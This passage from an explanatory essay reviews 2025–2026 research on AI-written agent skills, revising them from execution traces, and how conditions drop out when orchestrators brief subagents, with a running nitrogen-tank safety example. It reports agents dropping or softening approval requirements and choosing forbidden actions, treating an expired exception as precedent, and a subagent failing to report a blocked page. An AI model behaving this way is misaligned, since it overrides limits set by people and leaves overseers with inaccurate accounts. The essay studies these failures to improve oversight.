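When solvers did use a self-written skill, they could also repeat its mistakes. In one SkillsBench task, the agent has to find the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The scan is an STL file, a common format that stores a shape as coordinates without stating their units. The agent calculates the volume and multiplies it by the material's density.

Suppose the shape encloses 50 cubic units and the material weighs 2 grams per cubic centimetre. If each unit is a centimetre, the object weighs 100 grams. If each unit is a millimetre, it weighs 0.1 grams, because a cubic centimetre contains 1,000 cubic millimetres.

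The creator wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres, calling this a "critical gotcha", and built the conversion into a script. In both audited runs, the solver used the script without questioning it. Every other step was correct, but the mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill had the opposite warning, "Do not assume millimeters", and stated that no conversion was needed.

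The creator may have filled a gap in the task by assuming millimetres, which are common in 3D printing, and the script ran without an error. A note telling the solver to check the units would have been more useful, though less impressive.

Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the verifier to also accept the millimetre reading, so the same answers might pass today. The example is therefore better evidence that a solver will trust an unsupported assumption than that the assumption was false. A real part has only one mass, and to find it somebody has to know how the scanner was set or weigh the part.

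The curated version of a skill for measuring vital signs by radar included several checks on the result. The creator replaced them with a single script whose limits for a plausible answer were so wide that it let through its own implausible output.

### Good skills that agents leave unopened

Many solvers ignored the self-written skills, so it matters how often agents overlook good ones. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (April 2026), Liu, Ji and colleagues took 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and made the curated skills progressively harder to find. They also collected 34,198 public skills for the agents to search. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 passed.

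| Skills available | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with others from the collection | 43.5% |
| Whole collection, including the curated skills | 40.1% |
| Whole collection, without the curated skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Agents gained 20 points when they were told to load the curated skills, but less than a quarter of that gain remained when they had to search for them. When Claude could choose which skills to load, it loaded all the curated ones in only 49 percent of runs, and in 31 percent when other skills were mixed in. Agents choose skills by their names and short descriptions, so they may overlook good instructions if the name or description is vague.

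Loading a skill isn't always enough to improve an agent's work. Kimi K2.5 loaded at least one curated skill in 86 percent of runs, and telling it to load them all made almost no difference to its score. When Kimi and a Qwen model could search only general-purpose skills, they scored one or two points lower than with no skills, perhaps because they spent effort on unhelpful advice.

Li and colleagues are more optimistic, and conclude that agents usually find curated skills. The two teams used different models and harnesses, which may account for much of the disagreement. But if agents can leave even expert-approved skills unread, the low scores for AI-written skills that agents never opened are not evidence that the text was bad. A company that generates hundreds of skills may also make its best ones harder for agents to find, much as safety clutter makes useful procedures harder for people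 to find.

Liu and colleagues also question whether the human-written skills are a fair standard of comparison. One task asks for the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. Its three curated skills explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the data on flood thresholds and supply code for counting the days. Together they nearly amount to a solution. Li and colleagues rejected skills that contained file names or expected outputs from a task, but a skill can pass that check and still fit one task unusually closely.

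### Skills that agents read

In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) tested whether AI-written text helps an agent that does read it. They used 12 kinds of financial task, such as building a portfolio within set limits or estimating losses in a market shock. In one condition, the agent had to write up to three skills for itself, load them and then answer, all within 12 turns. The main results cover eight models.

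The agents loaded their own skills in 97.7 percent of attempts. Their average score rose from 36.6 to 37.1 out of 100, which could be chance, while the median number of tokens they used doubled. So the agents read the skills but gained little from them. Their average score didn't fall either, which suggests that the large losses in SkillsBench came less from what the skills contained than from how the experiment produced and delivered them.

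Human-written documents added 5.6 points without any accompanying software, about five points more than the documents agents wrote for themselves. The comparison favours the humans because the benchmark's developers wrote their documents knowing what the verifiers would check. For a task on identifying a portfolio's risks, their document listed the four labels that the verifier accepted. Agents scored 38.2 on that task with the human document and 5.5 with their own. This task accounts for about two-fifths of the human documents' overall lead.

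Bek and colleagues then ran a smaller test with four models and no limit on how much of a document the agent could read. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves now added 3.9 points compared with no skill. Agents scored another 6.6 points higher with documents written by people who knew how the work would be judged.

### A test that AI-written skills won

In a different experiment, from June 2026, the AI-written text did better. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 382 workplace tasks, from editing spreadsheets to configuring servers. Each skill came in two versions, one adapted by hand from public sources and one drafted by an AI model. The researchers put the skill directly in the prompt so that no agent could overlook it, and each model had to answer in a single response without tools.

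Twelve of the 13 models did better with the AI-written skills than with the handcrafted ones. On average, the models fully solved 34.1 percent of tasks with no skill, 34.1 percent with a handcrafted skill and 36.8 percent with an AI-written one. The AI-written skills' lead over the handcrafted ones shrinks to about one point when partly correct answers also count.

The two versions differed in scope as well as in author. The handcrafted skill for SQL, a language for querying databases, explained how to turn one kind of unfamiliar database into structured text. The AI-written version was a broad reference covering how to combine tables, speed up slow queries and connect from Python. A model working on varied database tasks would more often find relevant help in the broad reference. A Claude model had also drafted 288 of the 382 tasks. People reviewed every task, but the tasks may still have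 suited skills written by another model.

The humans in this experiment had written their skills for a different job, and agents did no better with those skills than with none. The AI's skills were easier to write than a site procedure would be, because they relied on general knowledge of SQL, which is the same everywhere and which developers train models on heavily.

These results fit the view that an author's detachment from the work matters more than whether the author is human, but they don't prove it. The SkillsBench and financial-task experiments compared instructions from people who knew the work with instructions from a model that was either told not to do the task first or given only a few turns to write and answer. Belikova and colleagues compared narrow human-written skills with broad AI-written ones. No team gave a human and a model the same experience of a task and then compared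 what they wrote. The experiments do count against the common practice of having a model write instructions before it has tried the work and assuming that the next agent will do better with them.

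## Whether revising from records of the work repairs AI-written instructions

Instructions that a model writes before trying a task may be poor because an AI wrote them or because the author hadn't tried the task. Researchers can separate these explanations by having the same model revise its instructions after seeing what happens when an agent uses them. Several teams did this in 2026. Revision usually helped when the model had reliable test results showing which attempts had succeeded, and often failed when the model had to judge success itself.

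### How Skill∞ revises a skill

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, does the tasks and revises the skills, so no stronger model supplies the knowledge. The method starts from a skill that names the task and gives only general advice, such as to inspect the inputs and check the result, and then follows a six-step cycle.

1. The model looks through the earlier versions of the skill, with their scores and reviews.
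2. An agent attempts practice tasks with the current version. The model reads the execution traces, along with the tasks' tests and reference solutions, and works out why attempts failed.
3. The model writes one or two revised versions. For each, it records what it observed, what it changed, what it expects to happen and what result would prove it wrong.
4. Agents use each revised version on a set of validation tasks, and a verifier scores the results.
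5. A separate AI reviewer, which has not seen the model's reasoning, examines each version. It rejects any that change nothing of substance, that agents never load or that nobody could use as written.
6. The model keeps an accepted version or goes back to an older one, then decides whether to continue. It can write at most four revised versions of each skill.

The score of a skill s on a set of tasks T is

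S(s; T) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ(s, t)

Here |T| is the number of tasks, n is the number of trials per task, and rⱼ(s, t) is the verifier's reward on trial j of task t. The formula averages the rewards within each task and then averages the results across tasks. If agents pass one task in all five trials and another in one trial out of five, the skill scores (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6.

A score can show that a skill is failing but not why, so the model also needs the traces of the agent's work. One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene as individual files and as merged groups. During practice, all 60 individual files passed but a merged file failed. The model found that the agent had left out nested parts and ignored the position of the objects that contained them, so it added a script that handled both. Agents failed every test trial with the starting skill and passed all five with the revised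 one.

The table shows the percentage of test trials that agents passed on 83 SkillsBench tasks.

| Field (number of tasks) | No skill | Self-written | Human-curated | Revised from traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (83) | 45.5 | 42.9 | 56.4 | 60.7 |
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0 | 41.4 | 47.1 | 65.7 |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4 | 45.7 | 68.6 | 51.4 |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0 | 42.9 | 67.1 | 57.1 |
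| Finance (9) | 28.9 | 17.8 | 37.8 | 26.7 |
| Office work (14) | 68.6 | 67.1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Media (9) | 55.6 | 51.1 | 68.9 | 84.4 |
| Industrial systems (11) | 23.6 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 92.0 |

GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse with a skill (a set of instructions) it had written in advance than with no skill. With a skill revised from records of the work, the same model scored 17.8 points higher than with the one it had written in advance. An AI wrote both versions, so AI authorship can't explain the difference.

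The revised skills' lead over human-curated skills is less secure. Without the five mathematics tasks, it would shrink from 4.3 points to about 1.3. Human-curated skills were well ahead in cybersecurity, natural science and finance, and in finance the revised skills did slightly worse than no skills at all. The method also reached 60.7 percent only after using the same cycle to improve its own instructions for revising skills. Before that it scored 55.9 percent, about level with the human-curated skills. The final version kept its lead when Tao and colleagues changed the model (66.5 percent against 61.2) and when they changed the harness (56.9 against 53.3). But the human experts' skills did not go through the same cycle of trial and revision, so the comparison can't show whether a model or a person learns more from the same failures.

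### Practising on a near copy of the test

Tao and colleagues took their practice tasks from *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method of the same kind. Software had generated a variant of each of the 83 test tasks, with different data and file names and sometimes a different subject. Each variant kept the original task's structure, test format and form of expected output.

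A skill that only memorised the practice answers would therefore fail, but the model could still learn in detail what the test would check. The results show that revision prepares an agent for another job of nearly the same form, but not that the skill would help with an unfamiliar one. Tao and colleagues don't explain how they chose the validation tasks, so it is unclear how much these differed from the practice tasks.

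For many workplace procedures, preparing for nearly the same job is enough, because a fitter who isolates a machine today will probably isolate the same machine next month. But a factory has no complete list of the machine's hazards to check the procedure against, and if it had one, the list could have been included in the procedure from the start.

An experiment in *SkillEvolver* suggests that access to the answers does not explain the whole improvement. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 passed 29.9 percent of trials without a skill, 48.2 percent after one round of learning from practice and 56.9 percent after two. A control method had the same practice tasks, tests and solutions, but it graded its own trials instead of running the real tests. It reached only 33.9 percent, although it cost more.

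The comparison exaggerates the difference because Zhang, Zhu and colleagues didn't apply their method to 20 tasks the agent could already do, while the control's skills roughly halved the pass rate on those tasks. On the harder tasks, their method still did much better overall. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the real tests.

Revision also fixed some skills that agents weren't opening. In a task on planning household actions, the first version of the skill gave correct instructions, but its short description didn't prompt agents to load it, and they failed every trial. After the model rewrote only the description, agents loaded the skill and passed all five trials.

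### When one failure becomes a rule for every job

Most studies of revision report how much a skill improves, but the improvement may not carry over to new tasks. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, compared five methods that revise skills and one that writes them once. They ran every method with the same model on six benchmarks, and hid the test tasks until each method had chosen its final skill. Of the 36 results, 21 showed an improvement on the practice tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, five of those 21 kept the whole improvement, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Ten of the 36 test scores were lower than with no skill.

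In one run, the agent's skill included an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one. After a revision changed this to always creating one, success on the practice tasks rose by 5 points and success on new tasks fell by 5. Human rule-makers overgeneralize in the same way when they respond to an accident on one machine with a rule for the whole company.

In a more damaging example from *SkillEvolver*, a model practiced on a medical form and learned that an agent should leave a field blank if the description didn't mention it. The test task was a California small claims form, on which some boxes must be marked "no" when a topic doesn't come up. Agents had passed all four attempts without a skill but failed all five with the skill. A second round of revision used the same medical form and only reinforced the rule. *SkillFlow* (2026) also reports that an incorrect early skill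 can keep harming later work.

Reading a revision is a poor way to predict its effect. Piao and colleagues had an AI judge rate finished skills from their text alone, and its ranking agreed with the test results for 86 percent of pairs. But the judge was much worse at rating single edits. It correctly rated the summary-file rule as harmful, but gave the same rating to an edit that had raised the test score by 10 points.

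Piao and colleagues therefore recommend running every edit and keeping it only if it fixes more than twice as many tasks as it breaks. Their own method keeps a general guide on how to write skills, and it writes a new skill for each task and discards that skill afterward. This method did best on all six benchmarks, but unlike the others, it could also check its output and try again once.

*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) followed 388 revised versions and found that some runs improved late, some stopped improving early and others produced worse versions. It describes revision as a search filtered by validation tests, so much of the benefit seems to depend on testing versions and discarding the bad ones.

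### Revising without a reliable test

A model that revises without a verifier may keep the wrong version. *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, June 2026) tested two existing methods, AutoSkill and Memento, neither of which had a verifier's results to learn from. On SkillsBench with GPT-5.2, agents scored 25.0 percent with no skill, 15.6 with Memento and 11.2 with AutoSkill. With Claude Opus 4.6, they scored 25.5 with no skill, 30.1 with Memento and 24.7 with AutoSkill. Yan and colleagues ran both methods with a Claude model, so part of the fall on GPT-5.2 may have come from giving it instructions written by a different model.

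These results are evidence against revision without outside feedback, but not against learning from traces that a verifier has scored. Yan and colleagues propose an approach between these two. Their system, OpenSkill, searches public documentation for facts it can check, such as the number of rows in a well-known dataset. It turns these facts into its own tests and revises the skill for up to three rounds. It scored 42.1 percent with GPT-5.2 and 43.6 percent with Opus 4.6, within three points of human-curated skills with both models.

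OpenSkill's tests were still a weak substitute for the real ones. Their results matched the real outcome on 60.7 percent of tasks, while always predicting failure would have been right on 51 percent. Of the tasks that passed OpenSkill's own tests, 43 percent failed the real ones, though in about half of those the agent got most of the task right. Longer practice against these tests lowered the score on SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, from 82.7 percent with up to three rounds to 78.0 percent with up to ten. An agent with no skill scored 81.6 percent.

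Agents revise instructions better with feedback from a source that knows the job than with their own feedback. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave some agents a "teacher" that could see the human-written skill and answer questions without revealing it. Agents with outside feedback improved over several rounds, while those relying on their own drifted. The best method closed only about 45 percent of the performance gap between no skill and the human-written one. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), agents scored 16.9 percent with no skill, 12.8 percent after revising from their own feedback and 22.1 percent with a teacher's feedback on batches of tasks.

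### How repeated rewriting strips out detail

Repeated revision can also erase lessons recorded in earlier rounds. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. One is brevity bias, the tendency of repeated optimisation to produce short, generic instructions. In earlier research on instructions for writing software tests, several rounds ended in near-identical lines such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which is reasonable advice but contains nothing about the software.

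Context collapse is more sudden. It occurs when a model that rewrites all its accumulated notes at every step replaces them with a short summary. In one run on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60 and accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent scored without notes.

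The remedy is to make small additions without rewriting the rest. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system called ACE that stores its notes as separate entries, each with a count of how often it helped or harmed. One model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the record of the attempt, and a third writes new entries. An ordinary program then adds these to the list and removes duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole list. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, the average score was 53.3 with no notes, 56.9 with ACE rewriting its notes in full, and 70.3 with ACE adding entries.

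ACE also needs good feedback. On a financial document labelling task, it raised accuracy from 70.7 to 76.7 percent when it received the correct answers as it worked, but accuracy fell to 67.3 percent without them. On a second financial task it improved even without the answers, so some tasks seem to provide enough feedback themselves.

The models in those tests are old, but repeated compression still causes problems for newer ones. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (November 2026) examined agents that pass notes to their successors. A new agent with the complete record did about as well as the one that had experienced the events. When a writer had the full record but only 300 characters for its note, the next agent scored 0.72 to 0.92 marks lower. When each writer had only the previous note and its own experience, GPT-6.1 Sol's successors scored a further 1.82 marks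 lower and GPT-6 Astra's a further 1.08. These were the tasks with the largest losses, and 300 characters is a severe limit, but the pattern suggests keeping the original record and consulting it for each revision.

Adding entries to the notes doesn't protect other documents that a model rewrites from them. *SpecForge* (2026) reports a test in which ACE used its notes to rewrite a whole set of software descriptions at once. The score fell from 0.670 to 0.604 because completely correct descriptions lost details, and ACE spent most of the next two rounds recovering. A company that regenerated its manual every month from a good list of lessons could lose correct steps in the same way.

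Revising from records of the work also suits AI agents better than human crews. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that models work well with long, detailed notes, while people often do better with concise ones. A procedure that grew after every job would soon resemble the 60-page method statements that nobody on Australian building sites read. A plant could give the crew a short version and keep the long one, with the reason for each entry, for whoever next revises the procedure.

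### What most safety work lacks

These methods work best when a verifier can check the results, the work is easy to repeat, and failures do no harm. Tao and colleagues limit their method to fields where software can score results reliably. Most safety work meets none of these conditions, but some office work comes close to meeting them all. For example, a company could rerun last year's purchase requests through a revised approval procedure and compare the decisions with the correct ones.

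A program can measure whether the merged 3D file has the right shape. But when someone clears a jammed machine without injury, that shows only that nothing went wrong that time. The flushing job that Ashraf and colleagues recorded also ended well, even though one of the worker's deviations could have caused an injury.

Ordinary results can even make the more dangerous method look better, because a worker who skips the lockout clears the jam sooner. Skill∞'s starting instructions tell the model to note avoidable detours and identify unnecessary guidance. That makes sense for exporting files, but a model that applied the same advice to a year of maintenance records might delete the check for stored air pressure because the cylinder had almost always been empty. The revised procedure could then include the kind of harmless-looking departure that Dekker warned about.

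Detecting rare accidents also takes far more trials than a workplace can run. To be 95 percent confident that a procedure injures someone less than once in 1,000 uses, an organisation would need about 3,000 uses without an injury. For a job that a crew does once a week, that would take 58 years. Agents could run those trials in parallel, and a failed trial would leave a bad file that somebody can delete, but a crew can't deliberately try a faulty tank-entry procedure because it could injure someone.

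### Simulators, near misses and drills

Simulators allow procedures to be tried repeatedly and to fail without harm. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), a model revised the skills of a simulated robot, and the robot's success rate on the first attempt rose from 58 to 70 percent after two updates, though not every update helped. With a real robot, revision raised success on six hard tasks from 88.3 to 93.3 percent. Plant operators could similarly try draft procedures in a training simulator, but the simulator can only reveal hazards that its designers included. If the designers didn't know that a tank shared a vent pipe with other equipment, the simulator would not show nitrogen reaching the tank through that pipe, however many times operators practiced entering it.

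Near-miss reports come from the real site, so they can reveal a hazard that no designer thought of. But they arrive irregularly, and only when someone notices the danger and is willing to report it. The error reports in the study by Mendoza and colleagues seem to have missed most deviations. One near miss is also a weak basis for a general rule, as the summary file showed. Before a company extends a new step to every machine, it could ask the crews on the other machines where that step would be wrong.

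Reports of failures also leave out what people did right. In a slide-formatting task in *SkillEvolver*, the model correctly learned from the failed attempts to number the list automatically. It missed that the one successful attempt had also centred the titles, and the revised skill failed all three test trials. Hollnagel advises studying ordinary successful work, so a supervisor revising a procedure after a near miss should also ask how crews did the same job on days without incident.

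An emergency drill can show that a valve is out of reach or that two steps need the same person at once. Drills are most useful for procedures that people seldom use. But a company can hold only a few drills a year, and people who know there is no fire may follow a checklist more calmly than they would in a real fire.

A workplace can also test for a hazard before it injures anyone. After a near miss with stored air, the maintenance team might add a step for venting the cylinder, predict that the pressure gauge will then read zero, and have a fitter record the reading before anyone reaches in. A reading above zero would show the fitter that the step had failed while the guard was still closed. This follows Skill∞'s practice of stating in advance what result would prove a revision wrong. This kind of test works only for hazards that somebody has thought to measure.

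## What happens when one AI writes the rules for other agents

A fitter given a bad procedure can still catch the error by checking the pressure gauge before reaching into the machine. When one agent writes instructions for another, there may be no person to catch an error before the second agent acts. In many AI systems, an agent called an orchestrator divides a person's goal into jobs and writes separate instructions, called a brief, for each one. Other agents, called subagents, do the jobs and send back summaries.

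Delegation can greatly improve performance. In 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* reported that a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent on the company's internal research test. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team of agents divided up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

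### One job, from the goal to the summary

Suppose a plant manager asks such a system to schedule this month's inspections of two storage tanks. The crew know that nitrogen from other equipment can reach the second tank through a shared vent pipe, so nobody may enter that tank until the equipment is off. The table shows what happens to this condition as the job proceeds.

| Stage | How the condition can drop out | Who can object |
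|---|---|---|
| The manager states the goal | The manager doesn't know about the pipe or assumes the system does | The crew, if anyone asks them |
| The orchestrator writes the brief | It leaves the condition out or softens it | The manager, if the system shows the brief |
| The subagent books the inspections | It treats the condition as advice | The subagent, if the brief or the records reveal a conflict |
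| The subagent returns a summary | It leaves out a doubt or a failed search | The orchestrator, if it checks the full record |
| The manager approves the schedule | The schedule shows only dates | The manager or the crew, if they remember the pipe |

A subagent briefed only to find the earliest free date has no reason to look for nitrogen. It books Tuesday and reports no conflicts because the calendar shows none. A human scheduler might have phoned the crew to arrange the visit and heard about the pipe.

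*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, describes a case in which a necessary detail was lost between agents. An orchestrator had a coding subagent write a tool for reviewing contracts. The tool would receive each contract in a field called "file_data", but that name was lost in the handover. The subagent's code looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64", so it never read the contract. The orchestrator's guidance included the instruction "Include relevant context", but the orchestrator could follow it only if it knew which details the coder would need. An agent that does the whole job itself can read the field name in the original file.

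*AppSci-Bench* distinguishes between details the orchestrator never obtained, details it had but didn't pass on, and details the subagent received but still got wrong. The right fix depends on which of these happened. If the manager had mentioned the pipe, a better brief would help, but if not, somebody would have to ask the crew.

Information can also get lost when subagents report back to the orchestrator. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent couldn't open a web page because the site barred automated visitors. It didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept making requests that ran into the same barrier. An orchestrator may also reject an accurate report. Another subagent correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator believed the year was 2022 and concluded that the subagent was wrong.

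### Vague briefs and weakened conditions

Early versions of Anthropic's research system allowed briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", according to ZenML's *building production multi agent research systems with claude*. Without detailed descriptions, subagents duplicated one another's work, left gaps or failed to find what they needed. Anthropic responded by giving each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. This helps divide the work, but a brief could contain all four and still omit the nitrogen, because none of them prompts the orchestrator to identify what is unusual about the site.

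*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified failures in 1,642 execution traces from seven multi-agent systems. In 11.8 percent of the failures, an agent didn't meet the task's requirements. In 6.8 percent it didn't ask for clarification, and in 2.8 percent it lost earlier context. An agent can break a requirement even when it is clearly written, so the 11.8 percent doesn't measure bad briefs alone. In a follow-up test, clearer descriptions of the agents' roles improved success by 9.4 percent, and an added check against the overall goal improved it by 15.6 percent. These systems used models from the GPT-4 era.

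Newer models still distort instructions when they delegate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and held private documents. Agents that passed on part of a job often dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements. When a request concerned documents the receiving agent didn't have, some agents objected, while others made assumptions without saying so. The study shows that these failures occur but doesn't estimate their rate.

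A condition can also stay in the text but no longer be presented as mandatory. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave a reviewing agent invented office tasks, such as sending a supplier's summary outside the company when security approval was missing. The reviewer correctly identified the obstacle every time. A model then wrote a handover note, and a third agent used it to choose an action without seeing the full policy. In one example, the note mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the third agent asked to send the summary.

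| How the handover treated the requirement | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left the approval for a later agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several simulated handovers | 97.2% | 31.9% |

These rates don't predict how an ordinary team would behave, because the researchers deliberately induced each kind of rewriting. They also had the third agent treat the handover as authoritative and not stop for a caveat alone, so a softened requirement was likely to lead to the forbidden action. But many real subagents are in a similar position, because they have only the brief to go on.

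In another study, Li and Wang gave a small model a task about financial rules. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that the loss of policy facts rose from 0 percent with a single agent to 85 percent with an orchestrator and subagents.

### Five handovers

Suppose each handover keeps a necessary condition with probability 0.95. The condition has to survive all of them, so its chance of surviving five is

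0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If a condition has a one in twenty chance of being lost at each handover, it will be missing after five handovers in almost one job in four. If a job has five such conditions and each is kept or lost independently of the others, all five will reach the end only 28 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that nobody restores a lost condition and that the handovers are independent, so a handover that receives the condition is equally likely to keep it whatever happened earlier. If the handovers aren't independent, the chance that the condition survives all five is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where each p is the probability that a handover keeps the condition if all the earlier ones did.

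Agents in a team often run on the same model, so they may overlook the same things. Suppose a model always drops the same 5 percent of conditions and keeps the rest, perhaps because the dropped ones concern shared pipes, which seem irrelevant to scheduling. All the loss then happens at the first handover. Any condition that survives it also survives the later ones, so a condition's chance of surviving five handovers is 0.95, better than the 0.77 calculated above.

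Checking is much less useful when the checkers share blind spots. Suppose two agents each compare the final brief with the original request, and each misses a lost condition one time in twenty. If their errors are independent, both will miss it one time in 400. If they have the same blind spot, both will miss it one time in twenty, and adding a third or fourth checker from the same model family won't help. The same kind of condition will also go missing on every job, so comparing one run with another won't reveal the loss.

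Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents give some reason to expect that two agents built on the same model will omit the same condition from a brief. A Chinese digest of the experiments by 冷眸 (2026), *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, reports that agents built on the same model varied little and tended to make the same key decisions. The experiments covered work such as finding software flaws and setting prices, so they don't show how often agents make the same omission in a brief.

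Other kinds of dependence make a chain worse than 0.77. For example, if one agent turns a requirement into a caveat, the next agent can more easily leave it out. All six models tested in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* lost knowledge at handovers, mostly when they summarised an earlier summary.

The 0.95 figure is only an illustration, and the true probability depends on the model and its instructions. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), information did not decay along the chain when a strong model was told to pass it on faithfully. With a weak model, how well the information survived depended much more on the format of the message. The researchers also planted errors in the weak model's messages at the third handover. Of the chains that contained the error at that point, 83 to 100 percent still had it at the sixth handover, depending on the format. Faithful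 copying would preserve a wrong tank number as well as the nitrogen condition.

### Rules that later agents inherit

Agents normally stop using a brief when its job ends. An orchestrator can also write standing rules that later agents will start from, by adding a line to a context file or saving a skill. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes plans, which usually serve one session, from skills, which persist across sessions.

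Suppose Tuesday's inspection passes without trouble, and the orchestrator then adds to the context file that tank 2 needs no special preparation. Every later scheduling agent will read this, including agents started months afterwards by people who never saw the original job. Each inspection that happens while the nitrogen equipment is off by chance will seem to confirm the rule. If an agent copies the line into a new skill, correcting the context file will no longer be enough. Likewise, the guess about millimetres in the SkillsBench task would have affected every scan weighed with that skill.

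A rule may remain in use after the doubt behind it has been lost. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tests whether handovers preserve the limits attached to facts, such as who may hear them or whether anyone has confirmed them. One of its examples is a fault described as "Probably caused by a home-network issue; not confirmed". In Chen and colleagues' summary, handovers kept the facts but dropped the limits. If an agent saved the home-network explanation as a rule without the words "not confirmed", later agents could look for every such fault in the wrong place.

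Temporary permission can become permanent in the same way. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a handover used an expired exception as a precedent for going ahead. Another handover left out that a ticket's approval couldn't be transferred, and so applied the approval to a copy of the ticket.

Standing rules can also outlast the model they were written for. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, says that instructions written for earlier models may need attention. An instruction that made an older agent check its work three times might only slow down a newer one.

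Standing rules are easier to review than briefs. A large team may write thousands of briefs in a day, and no person can read them all before the agents act. A context file of standing rules changes less often, and a correct rule benefits every later job. A reviewer with little time should probably spend it on the context file.

### Complete records and quiet corrections

Resilience engineers would worry that nobody in such a team remembers nitrogen coming through the pipe last winter, so nobody quietly corrects the text.

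Engineers can reply that when people quietly correct for a faulty procedure, the document stays wrong for the next person. An agent's harness, by contrast, can record every brief, command and result, and agents can be told to report anything that doesn't fit. After a failure, engineers can search the records for every job that used the same rule.

An Anthropic experiment shows how well this can work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The researchers told one lead agent to split up the work and the 999 helpers to check with the lead if a task was unclear. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. In an earlier project on the same theorem, Claude's first attempts had failed because agents lost track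 of what the others had done.

The team had advantages few workplaces could offer. It started with 60 precisely worded statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a bad brief could waste a helper's time but couldn't get a false proof accepted. Martin doesn't report a run without the instruction to ask about unclear tasks, so the experiment can't show how much the instruction helped.

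According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents can work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but they have more trouble working as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. That favours an orchestrator with subagents over a looser group, but a subagent that behaves like a tool may also be less likely to question its instructions.

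Complete records help only if somebody knows where to look. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that about 75 percent of failures in the multi-agent systems it tested were silent, meaning the system finished normally and gave an answer that looked plausible but was unusable. Records can also lack the reason for an action. Shekkizhar and colleagues found final records that nobody could trace back to the instruction authorising them.

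Agents also do not reliably check one another. In the same study, no agent went back to a source on its own initiative to test another agent's factual claim. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team whose later members gave a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. In another case, an agent held the correct minority view and criticism from the others suppressed it, so a team that has a way to raise objections can still lose a good one.

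The engineers' reply is convincing when a rule that doesn't fit the situation leaves a sign, such as a failed command or two records that disagree. It is much weaker in the nitrogen case, because the subagent can't report a conflict with something it has never encountered. Records would help investigators explain the accident and correct the rule everywhere, but only after somebody had entered the tank.

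### Practices for AI-written rules

Stating where a rule applies can prevent agents from using it elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is when it applies, π is the instructions, T is when to stop, and R is the name and inputs that other agents use to call it. Many context files contain only something like π. A rule drawn from the first tank could include the condition "tank 1 only". But stating a condition won't help if the orchestrator has no information about the pipe and mistakenly writes "all storage tanks".

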